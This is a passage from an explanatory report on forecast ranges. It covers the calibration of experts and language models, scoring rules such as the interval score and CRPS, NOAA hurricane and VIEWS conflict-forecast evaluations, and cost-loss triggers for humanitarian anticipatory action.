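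Song and colleagues therefore assume diminishing returns, meaning that an expert's information adds no more after others have contributed than it would on its own. The best method is then to average the midpoints and pull the result towards 50. The size of the pull depends on the number of experts, *n*, and the stated level of their ranges. Once that level reaches 1/√*n*, which is 71% for two experts and 32% for ten, the guarantee disappears and the worst-case rule ignores the ranges.

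For two experts, the best level to ask for is about 37%. If they gave ranges of 10 to 20 and 30 to 40 at that level, the average midpoint would be 25 and the method would forecast 50 − 0.73 × 25 ≈ 32. If these were 80% ranges, the method would forecast 50, which is above both experts' ranges.

That is a poor forecast for refugees because the method guards against a worst case in which the outcome can only be 0 or 100. An expert who gives 100 a 15% chance and another who gives it an 85% chance would both have to report an 80% range of 0 to 100, so their ranges don't show which outcome each thinks is more likely. Quantities that can take any value in between don't usually behave like this. Song and colleagues have not tested the method on real data, and they point out that other rules may do better in particular settings. Their 80% example comes from a survey that asked US finance chiefs for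 two growth rates, one with a one-in-ten chance that actual growth would be lower and one with a one-in-ten chance that it would be higher. An agency would lose less information by also asking such a panel for a best guess, or for a probability if the question is yes-or-no.

### Ranges from language models

Language models also often give ranges unprompted. When asked for the population of Montreal in 2027, GPT-5.1 forecast about 4.76 million and gave a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million, but did not attach a probability to the range.

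*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how often such ranges contain the true value. It used 1,000 numerical questions drawn from news articles, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. Each of the eleven models could search about 320,000 earlier articles before giving a 90% range. No model's ranges contained the true value 90% of the time. The highest rate was 79.1%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed by 75.3% for GPT-5.4, and the lowest was 61.5%, for DeepSeek v3.2.

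Coverage also fell as the quantities grew. Most models' ranges contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but fewer than 65% of those above 100,000. Sorting questions by their answers exaggerates this a little, because a surprisingly large answer puts its question in a higher group. The models widened their ranges when their central estimates were worse, but not by enough.

GPT-5.4's ranges contained the outcome 75% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% ranges, and 68% when it gave no level. More reasoning helped some models, raising Claude Opus 4.5 from 65% to 73% in a version of the test without searching, but did little for GPT-5.1. Asking for 95% ranges widened them too little, so they fell further short of the requested level.

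Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, found much better calibration in tests that included newer models. Six models without internet access read researchers' published plans for economic experiments and forecast how large the effects would be, such as how much a new pricing scheme would change the share of visitors who buy. Vivalt compared the forecasts with results that appeared in 2026, after each model's training data ended. The full set had 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

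The 80% ranges from five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, contained the actual result between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from 80%. GPT-5.1's ranges did so only 65.3% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so a user could tell from the width which forecasts to trust less. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, was tested on 862 questions, but they came from only 21 papers. Forecasts for the same experiment tend to be right or wrong together, so this is weaker evidence than 862 independent questions would provide.

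Two models appear in both studies. GPT-5.1 fell about 15 points short of its stated level in each. Claude Opus 4.6 fell 16 points short on the news questions but was among the well-calibrated models on the experiments. Good calibration on one type of question is weak evidence of good calibration on another, so an agency needs a track record on questions like its own. The experiments were probably easier to judge, because effects in economics mostly fall within a narrow, familiar span, while the answers to news questions can be anything from a percentage to a budget in the billions.

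Ranges can also change which projects get chosen. Suppose project A has a forecast effect of 0.10 standard deviations and a 90% quantile of 0.15, and project B has a forecast of 0.06 and a 90% quantile of 0.30. A funder who picks by the average forecast takes A. A funder who can run a cheap pilot and drop the project if it fails might prefer B because it has a better chance of a large success. Vivalt ranked the questions both ways and found that switching from the average to the 90% quantile replaced 21.2% to 39.6% of the questions in the top tenth, depending on the model.

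Some of those replacements would be mistakes. Vivalt asked for ranges for the result a study would report, and small studies produce noisier results than large ones. Project B's high quantile could mean that the programme might work very well, or only that the trial is small. A funder would want a range for the true effect, without the trial's noise. The ranking also leaves out each project's cost.

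### How people compare

People's ranges are also usually too narrow, often by more. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from financial executives over ten years. The executives' 80% ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked people for ranges around facts such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight, and found that the ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

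People and models can be compared by how much wider each range would have to be to reach its stated coverage. The last column gives this factor, assuming that errors follow a bell curve. Real errors usually include more extreme misses, so the true factors are probably higher.

| Forecaster and question | Stated level | Coverage | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, news questions | 90% | 79.1% | 1.3 times |
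| DeepSeek v3.2, news questions | 90% | 61.5% | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.1, economic experiments | 80% | 65.3% | 1.4 times |
| Executives, stock market returns | 80% | 36% | 2.7 times |

The comparison is rough because none of these studies put the same questions to people and models. Stock returns are among the hardest things to forecast, and a crash makes thousands of executives wrong at once, so the 13,300 forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests. The results don't show that a language model's range is more reliable than an expert's on any given question. They support widening a range from either source unless that source's past ranges have contained the outcome as often as they should.

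## Scoring ranges once the outcome is known

An agency can only decide whether to widen a forecaster's ranges if it keeps the old ones and scores them. The simplest measures are coverage and mean width. For *n* past ranges, each running from a lower end *L* to an upper end *U*,

coverage = number of ranges that contained the outcome ÷ *n*

mean width = sum of the widths (*U* − *L*) ÷ *n*

A forecaster can make either measure look perfect. The interval score is harder to game because it adds a penalty for misses to the width:

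interval score = (*U* − *L*) + (2 ÷ *a*) × distance of the outcome outside the range

Here *a* is one minus the stated level, and the distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the range. Lower scores are better. Each unit outside the range adds 20 points to the score for a 90% range, about 6.7 for a 70% range, and 4 for a 50% range. The penalty is larger at higher levels because misses should be rarer.

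Suppose the four-week hospital total really follows the ministry's forecast, a bell curve with a mean of 460 and a standard deviation of about 56. The table shows how five ways of reporting a "90%" range would do on average.

| Range reported | Coverage | Mean width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 to 550 | 89% | 180 | 231 |
| 415 to 505 | 58% | 90 | 358 |
| 280 to 640 | 99.9% | 360 | 360 |
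| 460 to 460 | 0% | 0 | 894 |
| 0 to 800 nine times in ten, 800 to 800 the tenth time | 90% | 720 | 1,400 |

The honest range, 370 to 550, covers the outcome 89% of the time instead of 90% only because its ends are rounded to the nearest ten. Scoring on coverage alone would favour the forecaster who sometimes reports the hard bound and sometimes misses deliberately, while scoring on width alone would favour the one who always reports 460. The interval score ranks both below all the others.

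The reason is the same as for the calendar shop's order. Raising the upper end by one patient always adds 1 to the width, and it cuts the penalty by 20 whenever the total lands above the range. This improves the expected score as long as the chance of a higher total is above 1 in 20, so the forecaster should stop at the 95% quantile. The same reasoning puts the lower end at the 5% quantile. For any stated level, the break-even chance at each end is *a* ÷ 2, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the quantiles they believe in.

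The stated level has to be fixed in advance. If the ministry had asked for 50% ranges, 415 to 505 would have scored better than 370 to 550 (144 against 190). FEWS NET's bands and the CDC's "likely" range for flu have no stated level, so nobody can calculate an interval score for them without guessing one.

### Scoring several ranges or a whole distribution

Many forecasters publish a median and several ranges. The weighted interval score, which is common in epidemic forecasting, combines them into one number. With *K* ranges, it multiplies each range's interval score by that range's *a* ÷ 2, adds half the distance between the median and the outcome, and divides the sum by *K* + ½.

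Suppose the ministry published a median of 460, a 50% range of 420 to 500 and a 90% range of 370 to 550, but 580 patients arrived. The 50% range scores 80 + 4 × 80 = 400, and a quarter of that is 100. The 90% range scores 180 + 20 × 30 = 780, and a twentieth of that is 39. The median missed by 120, half of which is 60. The weighted score is (100 + 39 + 60) ÷ 2.5, or about 80 patients. It would have been about 12 if 460 had arrived.

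If a forecaster gives only a single number, every range has zero width and the weighted score equals the absolute error. An agency can therefore use the score to compare teams that publish ranges with teams that don't.

With more and more evenly spaced levels, the weighted score approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which covers the complete distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1 if the outcome is at most *x*, or − 0 if it is higher)² d*x*

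*F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be *x* or less. The CRPS is small when *F*(*x*) rises steeply near the actual outcome. For the ministry's full bell curve, the CRPS is 89 if 580 patients arrive and 13 if 460 do.

In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) compare two forecasts of deaths in a conflict. The first gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101. The second gives equal chances to no deaths and 120. If nobody dies, the first forecast scores 0.1² × 101 ≈ 1 and the second scores 0.5² × 120 = 30. If 101 people die, the first scores 0.9² × 101 ≈ 82 and the second scores 30 again. Lower scores are better, so the second forecast does better on average over the two outcomes, with 30 against 41.

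That average gives 101 deaths a probability of one half. If the probability is one in ten, as the first forecast implies, the first forecast's average score is 9 and the second's is still 30. Proper scores reward honesty only on average, so a score from one or two outcomes can easily favour the worse forecaster.

These scores are in the units of the quantity being forecast, so the largest places dominate any average. Suppose one region has a 90% range of 100 to 400 patients and 800 arrive, while another has a range of 10 to 40 and 80 arrive. Both forecasts were wrong by the same proportion, but the first scores 8,300 and the second 830. Taking natural logarithms of the ends and the outcome before scoring gives both regions 15.2. Forecasters still get the best expected score by reporting their true quantiles, because the logarithm of a quantile is the same quantile of the logarithm.

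Zero has no logarithm, so forecasters usually add 1 to every count before taking logarithms. The choice of 1 is arbitrary, and it strongly affects the scores when most of the counts are zero. On this scale, going from no deaths to one counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,001. This suits comparing forecasting skill across places of different size, but an agency shipping supplies cares about the absolute shortfall, which the allocation score measures directly.

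### The 2026 Atlantic hurricane season

NOAA's hurricane outlook is easy to score because it gives a range for a whole season at a stated probability, which can be compared with an official count. *North Atlantic Seasonal Hurricane Prediction*, by Klotzbach, Saunders and colleagues, describes how the agency makes the outlook. NOAA collects a range from each of its statistical and climate models, then averages the lower ends and the upper ends separately. Each forecaster uses the result as guidance for their own 70% ranges, and the team agrees on a final version. If the models' ranges are too narrow, the forecasters have to widen them by judgement.

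The level has been 70% since May 2003. In its August update, NOAA (2026) expects activity to fall within the ranges in 7 out of 10 seasons with similar conditions, and notes that more extreme seasons are possible.

According to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), published six days before the official end of the season, the Atlantic had 10 named storms. Only one, Isaias, became a hurricane, and it was a major one. With *a* = 0.3, the penalty is 2 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 6.7 points for each storm by which the count falls outside a range. The table gives each range and its interval score.

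| | Named storms | Hurricanes | Major hurricanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| NOAA, May | 8 to 14: **6** | 3 to 6: **16.3** | 1 to 3: **2** |
| NOAA, August | 7 to 13: **6** | 2 to 6: **10.7** | 0 to 2: **2** |
| Average season, with May's widths | 11 to 17: **12.7** | 5.5 to 8.5: **33** | 2 to 4: **8.7** |
| Past seasons with a strong El Niño | 6 to 11: **5** | 2 to 4: **8.7** | 0 to 2: **2** |

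The hurricane count was two below the May range, so that range scored 3 + 2 × 6.7 ≈ 16.3. The August range was wider, but it extended down to 2, so its score was lower. The count of one major hurricane equaled the lower limit of the May range for major hurricanes, which counts as inside.

NOAA's ranges did much better than ranges of the same width around an average season. The last row uses the lowest and highest counts from earlier years with a strong El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that usually suppresses Atlantic hurricanes. These ranges come from a few seasons and have no stated confidence level, so scoring them as 70% ranges is only a rough comparison. Even so, NOAA's ranges did no better this year than these historical ranges.

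In May, NOAA gave a 55% chance of below-normal activity for the season, and in August it raised that to 75%. Activity was below normal, so the NOAA administrator's statement that the El Niño forecast helped the agency to "accurately forecast this season" is fair for the season as a whole. The hurricane count, however, fell below both of NOAA's forecast ranges and below the count in every earlier season with a strong El Niño.

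One miss among three 70% ranges is about what a calibrated forecaster should expect, because an average of 0.9 in three will miss. The three ranges also describe the same season, so they are not independent tests.

### How little a short record proves

Coverage is a proportion, and its standard error over *n* independent forecasts with true coverage *p* is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For 25 seasons at a true 70%, the standard error of the observed coverage is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.092, or about 9 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated forecaster will usually get between 13 and 22 hits, or 52% to 88% coverage. A forecaster whose "70%" ranges contain the outcome only 55% of the time still has about one chance in seven of getting 17 or more hits and appearing well calibrated. The gap between 60% and 70% coverage reaches two standard errors only after about 84 seasons.

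NOAA staff members Blake, Pasch and Bell found in *Verification of 12 years of NOAA seasonal hurricane forecasts* that the May ranges up to 2009 contained the outcome less often than the 70% target. They recommended widening the May ranges, which were about as wide as the August ones although forecasters know less in May. In 2026 the ranges for named storms and major hurricanes still had the same width in both months, and the range for hurricanes was narrower in May.

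NOAA's *Seasonal Forecasts Verification* lists forecasts and outcomes from 2000 to 2024, but it replaces each forecast range with its midpoint. It therefore shows the size of the errors but not the coverage. Calculating exact coverage would require the original ranges, which are in the yearly outlooks listed in NOAA's *Atlantic Hurricane Outlook Archive*.

The midpoints allow a test of a simpler rule, which sets every range at three named storms either side of the midpoint, the width NOAA used in 2026. The test starts in 2003, when the 70% level became fixed.

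| Named storms, 2003–2024 | Seasons inside | Coverage | Mean interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May midpoint ± 3 | 13 of 22 | 59% | 17.1 |
| August midpoint ± 3 | 15 of 22 | 68% | 10.8 |
| 14 to 20 every year, chosen with hindsight | 15 of 22 | 68% | 17.2 |

With 22 seasons, the standard error of coverage is about 10 percentage points, so neither 59% nor 68% is clearly different from 70%. The scores separate the forecasts better than coverage does. The August ranges and the fixed range contain the outcome equally often, but when the August ranges miss, they miss by much less.

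The May ranges score about the same as a fixed range of 14 to 20, though nobody in 2003 could have known that this range was a good choice. Klotzbach and colleagues also found the August outlooks far more skilful. NOAA's August forecasts of named storms were the best of three groups' between 2003 and 2014, with a mean squared error 60–80% lower than that of forecasts based on past averages.

Mean scores from such a short record also depend heavily on a few seasons. The 2005 season, with 28 storms, and the 2020 season, with 30, account for more than 60% of the penalties for the May ranges.

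Further tests check whether the misses lean to one side or come in clusters. Of the nine May misses, seven were above the range. If each side were equally likely, seven or more would be above it about 9% of the time. Five of the nine came in a row, from 2019 to 2023. If nine misses were scattered at random over 22 seasons, a run of five or more would occur about 7% of the time.

Both patterns are hints at most, because anyone who checks a record for several patterns may well find one by chance. The first has some support from Blake and colleagues, who found that NOAA's forecasts of named storms were too low on average in the years up to 2009.

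### Why overlapping forecasts add less than they seem to

An agency can build a longer record by forecasting more often, but extra forecasts of the same outcomes add less evidence than forecasts of new ones. NOAA's May and August outlooks for 22 seasons are 44 forecasts of only 22 outcomes.

Suppose the health ministry forecasts the next four weeks' admissions every Monday. After a year it has 52 ranges to check, but they overlap, as the past windows did when the ministry built its range. The number of independent forecasts that would be equally informative about coverage is roughly

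*n* ÷ (1 + 2 × the sum of the correlations between hits one, two, three… forecasts apart)

If the weekly errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the errors in two totals have a correlation of 0.75 when the forecasts start one week apart, 0.5 at two weeks and 0.25 at three. Hits, meaning ranges that contain the actual total, are less correlated, at about 0.38, 0.16 and 0.04 for calibrated 90% ranges. The 52 forecasts are therefore equivalent to about 52 ÷ 2.16 ≈ 24 independent ones, where 2.16 is 1 + 2 × (0.38 + 0.16 + 0.04). This makes the standard error of the coverage 6 percentage points, compared with 4 if all 52 were independent.

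The overlapping forecasts are still useful, since the year contains only 13 windows that don't overlap. But the gain from including them shrinks as the horizon grows. Five years of monthly forecasts for the following twelve months make 60 ranges, which provide about as much information as 11 independent ones. They provide even less if errors persist from week to week or month to month, as they usually do.

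The same discount applies across places. If one drought pushes need above the forecast in ten countries, those ten results are closer to one test of the forecast than to ten.

### The VIEWS conflict-forecasting challenge

A public contest with fixed rules is a stronger test than forecasters' checks of their own records. In April 2023 the VIEWS project invited researchers to forecast monthly deaths in armed conflicts that involve a state. Teams could forecast for every country in the world, for squares about 55 km wide covering Africa and the Middle East, or for both. Hegre and colleagues describe 24 contributions from 13 teams.

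For each place and month, teams submitted up to 1,000 possible death counts, from which the organisers could calculate any quantile. In the first part of the contest, teams forecast all twelve months of each year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to the previous October. In the second, they submitted forecasts in June 2024 for July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. The second part is the cleaner test because nobody could tune a model to outcomes that had not happened yet.

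The main score was the CRPS. The organisers also used the interval score for 90% ranges and a version of the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome. An ordinary logarithmic score is infinite when that probability is zero, so the organisers grouped death counts into 11 bins and added one imaginary draw to each.

All three scores judge each month separately, so a team could do well without getting the range for the year's total right.

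Hegre and colleagues published scores for several simple benchmarks. These are the averages for countries from 2018 to 2023:

| Benchmark | CRPS | Interval score |
|---|---|---|
| The last known month's deaths continue, with some random variation | 158.2 | 3,137 |
| No deaths anywhere | 56.8 | 1,137 |
| Random draws from any country's past 20 years | 56.2 | 1,101 |
| The same country's past 12 months | 49.4 | 874 |

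The best benchmark, which the organisers call Conflictology, uses a country's last 12 monthly death counts as the forecast distribution for each month of the next year. Anyone can calculate it in a spreadsheet. The organisers added it on their scoring committee's advice after the contest had begun, so it was not an official benchmark the teams had to beat. The worst benchmark assumes that deaths will continue at the most recent month's level. Its average score is so poor mainly because it scored 679 for 2023, when it projected the deaths of October 2022 through the whole year.

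For the small squares, forecasting no deaths anywhere is hard to beat, because about 99% of monthly counts are zero. A square with a 4% chance of violence has a 90% range of 0 to 0, the same as a square with no chance of violence. The interval score therefore cannot reward a forecaster for identifying the 4% risk, which may be the warning a government needs, but the CRPS and the logarithmic score can.

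*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) first estimates the chance of any deaths in a square and then, separately, how many there would be. Its main model had a better CRPS than every benchmark in each of the six test years, but its lead over the best one ranged from 10% in 2018 to 0.3% in 2022. In 2021, the 12-month benchmark had a better interval score than the main model, 17.87 against 17.98.

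These averages mostly reflect how deadly the year was. A forecast that is always zero has a CRPS equal to the average number of deaths, which was about ten times higher in 2022 than in 2019. Even for Mittermaier and colleagues' main model, the yearly CRPS had a correlation of more than 0.999 with total deaths. In their simulations, small differences in the scores corresponded to sizeable differences in forecast quality. When they ranked the forecasts country by country, their models clearly beat the benchmarks in the countries and years that had any violence, but the benchmarks ranked higher in peaceful countries.

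Their lead on the logarithmic score is much smaller than they report. They give the 12-month benchmark a score of about 0.86 each year, whereas Hegre and colleagues give it between 0.08 and 0.10. Scoring the benchmark's 12 draws as they are produces the higher figure, because the 11 imaginary draws then carry almost as much weight as the 12 real ones. The organisers first expand the 12 draws to 1,000. On the organisers' figures, the model is still ahead, at 0.07 to 0.09, but only slightly.

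The results for the real future changed as the months passed. In February 2025, the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reported that Conflictology led the rankings for both countries and squares. An entry that models how countries move between states of conflict was close behind for countries, and Mittermaier and colleagues' models were among the next best for squares. After the forecasting period ended, Mittermaier and colleagues reported that their models had finished first among all contributions for squares. That puts them ahead of the other teams, but not necessarily ahead of Conflictology.

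## Using a range to trigger an early warning

An aid agency that trusts a forecaster's record still has to decide whether to act on each new range. Tents, food and cash take weeks to arrange, so waiting for certainty delays help, but acting on every hint means spending money on emergencies that never happen.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose an agency can prepare now for a wave of displacement at a cost of $1 million. If it doesn't, and more than 50,000 people flee their homes in the next six months, its late response will cost an extra $8 million that preparing would have avoided. Preparing costs $1 million whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if the number stays below 50,000 and $8 million if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability of crossing 50,000, waiting costs *p* × $8 million on average, so preparing is cheaper when *p* is above 1/8, or 12.5%. For any cost *C* and avoidable loss *L*,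 the rule is to act when

*p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

The right-hand side is the cost-loss ratio. *L* includes only the loss that acting would avoid, so if preparing prevented half of the $8 million loss, the ratio would double to 0.25.

The rule also works with quantiles. If the chance of crossing the threshold is above 20%, the 80% quantile is above the threshold, so an agency with a *C*/*L* ratio of 0.2 should act whenever that quantile is above the threshold. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) shows that an agency with any ratio should use the quantile at level 1 − *C*/*L*. The calendar shop's order followed the same rule.

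Suppose the 90% range for the number of people displaced over the six months is 20,000 to 60,000, and the forecast follows a bell curve. Its mean is 40,000 and its standard deviation is 20,000 ÷ 1.645 ≈ 12,160. The trigger of 50,000 is 0.82 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of crossing it is about 20.5%.

| Cost-loss ratio | Quantile to watch | Its value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
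| 0.125 | 87.5% | 54,000 | Act |
| 0.2 | 80% | 50,200 | Act, narrowly |
| 0.25 | 75% | 48,200 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 50% | 40,000 | Wait |

Agencies with ratios of 0.125 and 0.25 should make opposite decisions from the same forecast. If they compared only a point forecast, the median of 40,000, with the threshold, both would wait, but that rule is right only for a ratio of 0.5.

The rule *p* > *C* ÷ *L* minimizes the average cost over many decisions. An agency that could not survive a single $8 million loss might act at a lower probability. An agency with enough money for only one response should wait for a higher probability, because spending the money now leaves nothing for a worse crisis next month. If keeping the money available is worth *K*, the rule becomes *p* > (*C* + *K*) ÷ *L*. With a $1 million response and an $8 million loss, a *K* of $1 million would raise the trigger from 12.5% to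 25%.

### What the two endpoints leave out

The 20.5% figure assumes a bell curve, which displacement rarely follows. In *Predictive modeling of movements of refugees and internally displaced people*, Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz (2022) found that a region of Somalia received a mean of 3,036 displaced people a month but a median of only 657, because arrivals were extremely high in a few months.

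The table shows three forecasts with the same 90% range of 20,000 to 60,000. The second has a long upper tail (its logarithm follows a bell curve). The third is the mirror image of the second and might describe a war in which heavy displacement is likely but a ceasefire could keep the number low.

| Shape of the forecast | Median | Chance of crossing 50,000 | Ratio 0.125 | Ratio 0.2 | Ratio 0.25 |
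|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 40,000 | 20.5% | Act | Act | Wait |
| Long upper tail | 34,600 | 14% | Act | Wait | Wait |
| Long lower tail | 45,400 | 33% | Act | Act | Act |

A long upper tail makes this trigger less likely, because more of the probability is near the bottom of the range. Triggers well above the range become more likely. For example, the chance of more than 80,000 displaced people is about 0.05% under the bell curve and 0.6% with the long upper tail, twelve times as high.

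Publishing the median with the range would let an agency detect the skew in this example. Publishing the probability of crossing 50,000 would let an agency decide whether to issue a warning, but only if it uses that trigger.

### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

If the forecaster is overconfident and the true spread is 1.5 times what the range implies, the correct 90% range is 10,000 to 70,000. The published range then contains the outcome only 73% of the time. The true chance of crossing 50,000 is about 29%, so the agency with a ratio of 0.25 waits when it should act.

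To see how such mistakes add up, suppose acting costs this agency $2 million and can prevent an $8 million loss. The agency receives 500 forecasts for different districts, with 100 centred on each of five values: 20,000, 30,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. Every published 90% range extends 20,000 either side of its centre. The agency acts on the 200 forecasts centred on 50,000 or 60,000. A miss is a crossing it did not prepare for, and a false alarm is an action with no crossing.

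| Situation | Actions | Misses | False alarms | Total cost | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges are calibrated | 200 | 26 | 71 | $610 million | 0.57 |
| True spread is 1.5 times as wide | 200 | 48 | 79 | $783 million | 0.33 |
| Same wide spread, ranges corrected | 300 | 19 | 150 | $749 million | 0.38 |

The last column, relative economic value, compares a forecast with the best the agency could do without one. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) gives the expected cost per forecast, as a share of the loss, as

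α × (*H* × *s* + *F* × (1 − *s*)) + *s* × (1 − *H*).

Here α is the cost-loss ratio and *s* is how often the event happens. *H* is the share of events the agency acted on, and *F* is the share of non-events it acted on. The first part is the cost of acting and the second is the loss from misses. In the calibrated case, *s* is 0.31, *H* is 0.83 and *F* is 0.20, so the expected cost is 0.15. Without a forecast, the agency could always act, at a cost of 0.25, or never act, at a cost of 0.31. A perfect forecast would cost 0.25 × 0.31 ≈ 0.08. The forecast therefore achieves (0.25 − 0.15) ÷ (0.25 − 0.08), or about 57% of the possible saving. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on forecasting extreme rain, explains that the value is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for the best fixed strategy, and negative for a forecast that does worse than the best fixed strategy.

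Overconfidence nearly doubles the misses. Correcting the ranges cuts them to 19, but only because the agency then also acts on the forecasts centred on 40,000, which raises false alarms to 150. Each miss costs four times as much as acting, so the correction still saves money, but only about 4%. Most of the extra cost compared with the first row comes from the greater uncertainty, which recalibration cannot remove.

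For an agency with a high ratio, overconfidence causes false alarms instead. An overconfident forecast centred on 60,000 gives a 79% chance of crossing the trigger when the true chance is 71%, so an agency with a ratio of 0.75 would act when it should wait.

An agency that cannot get better ranges can adjust its trigger instead. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues use past cases to find the forecast value at which the event's observed frequency equals the cost-loss ratio, and set the trigger there. In this example, events with a stated chance of 16% happen 25% of the time, so the agency with a ratio of 0.25 should act when the stated chance reaches 16%. Finding that threshold requires a long record of forecasts and outcomes.

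Calibrated ranges can be too wide to change any decision. Suppose that, in the calibrated case, a forecaster ignores local conditions and gives every district the same calibrated 90% range, 10,000 to 70,000. The chance of crossing 50,000 is then 31% everywhere, so the agency acts all 500 times, which causes 344 false alarms and costs $1 billion. The agency could have acted everywhere without a forecast, so the forecast has no value.

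Ranges that vary can also be worthless to a particular agency. If the chance of crossing moves between 5% and 20%, an agency with a ratio of 0.25 never acts, but one with a ratio of 0.1 can use the forecasts. For this reason, *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model, reports the model's value for many ratios. Similarly, *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which compares ways of combining probabilities, points out that an error in a probability adds cost only when it changes the decision.

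### A two-stage flood trigger in Bangladesh

In anticipatory action, humanitarian agencies agree on a trigger, a set of activities and the money for them before a disaster, then release the money when a forecast meets the trigger. Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2015) argued in *Forecast-based financing* that agencies regularly overlook the time between a warning and a disaster, when short-term measures such as evacuation are still possible. In *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action*, Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2016) blamed this partly on money, since most funding goes to the response after a disaster and managers have little incentive to act on a warning. The approach has since grown to a global scale, according to the Climate Centre's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025*.

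Bangladesh has one of the best-documented triggers. Hassan (2021), in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, describes its two stages for the Jamuna river:

1. Agencies get ready when a global flood model gives a probability above 50%, ten days ahead, that the flow will stay above 100,000 cubic metres per second for three days. The river reaches this flow about once in five years.
2. They act when the national forecast, five days ahead, puts the water at least 0.85 metres above the government's "danger level".

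The trigger height is based on a survey in which villagers said they had to leave once water covered the floor, about 1 metre above the danger level. The designers lowered the trigger to 0.85 metres because the five-day forecast is typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres.

That adjustment turns a point forecast into a rough range. If errors follow a bell curve and average 15 centimetres in size, a forecast of exactly 0.85 metres means a 21% chance that the water will pass 1 metre. If they average 30 centimetres, the chance is 34%. The second stage therefore suits agencies with cost-loss ratios of about 0.2 to 0.35.

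The first stage has a stricter probability threshold than the second, which is backwards if getting ready costs less than acting. Hassan checked both stages against records since 1987. The global model's flow passed the first trigger five times, but the water reached the second trigger in only two of those floods, so three of the five readiness signals were false alarms. The water also reached the second trigger three times without any signal from the first, so the first stage missed three of five activations. These counts are very small, and the check used the model's simulated flow instead of real ten-day forecasts, which would probably do worse. If the first stage misses a flood, the second can still release the money, but agencies lose several days of preparation.

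A lower first trigger would catch more floods but produce more false alarms, a trade-off that people in Bangladesh may not accept. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Reading, Hossain reports that stakeholders wanted a probability of at least 50% before preparing, and 10 to 20 days' notice. RIMES's *Fifteen day-ahead flood forecasts saved livelihoods in Bangladesh* describes a project in the north of the country that starts its first measures when the probability is above 60%.

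These triggers are high if the usual claims about savings are right. CERF (2025), the UN's emergency fund, cites an estimate that each dollar of anticipatory action returns up to seven dollars. If those seven dollars were all losses avoided when a flood came, the ratio of cost to avoided loss would be about 0.14, so agencies should act once the chance of a flood reaches 14%. Either the typical saving is much smaller than seven to one, or agencies care a lot about avoiding false alarms and keeping scarce money for later.

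On 4 July 2020, the system forecast severe floods from 18 July. CERF released its money within four hours, and more than 220,000 people had received help by the time the water became life-threatening. OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025) reports another activation in 2024. The agencies had less notice that time, and ReliefWeb puts the activation four days before the flood.

Flash floods give even less time. In April 2026, the UN's World Food Programme added rainfall forecasts to river levels in its Bangladesh trigger to reduce false alarms. Requiring two signals to agree reduces false alarms, but it cannot reduce missed floods and may increase them.

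### The record of false alarms and late activations

CERF had committed $124.7 million to 25 trigger frameworks in 20 countries by November 2025. It designs them for shocks that happen about once every three to five years. Five of the frameworks were still under development, so the other 20 should have activated about four to seven times in a year. Eight activated in 2025, slightly above that range, but the year had severe storms. Burkina Faso's drought framework, agreed in 2022, had not activated by December 2025.

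The time between a trigger and the event varied widely:

| Activation | Trigger reached | Event | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala, drought, 2025 | 24 July | Dry season forecast from September | Over five weeks |
| Cuba, Hurricane Melissa, 2025 | 24 October | Landfall on 29 October | Five days |
| Mozambique, Cyclone Jude, 2025 | 8 March | Landfall on 10 March | 36 hours |

Katch (2026) explains in *From Pilot to Policy* that a 36-hour lead time let Mozambique do little except issue warnings and prepare evacuation centres. A government review afterwards called for 96 hours. Storm forecasts are less certain at 96 hours than at 36, so the longer lead time will probably bring more false alarms.

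CERF's list of activations cannot show how many shocks its triggers missed, because a missed shock produces no activation. The *Pilot phase Review* (2025) from the IFRC, the international Red Cross and Red Crescent federation, gives more information on trigger errors. It covers the IFRC's simplified early action protocols, small plans that release up to about 220,000 Swiss francs to national societies when a trigger is met. Of the 21 protocols the IFRC had approved by June 2025, five had activated. The hazard followed in Kazakhstan (a cold wave), Nigeria (floods) and Greece (a heatwave), but not in Djibouti or Nepal. Two of the three correct activations came much closer to the event than planned.

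Two false alarms in five activations is a reasonable rate for agencies with low ratios. At a ratio of 0.125, the least certain activations should produce seven false alarms for each correct one. But the IFRC worries that false alarms drain its fund and reduce communities' trust in it, and a simple calculation of supplies and savings leaves out both effects. Five activations are also too few to estimate the rate with any precision.

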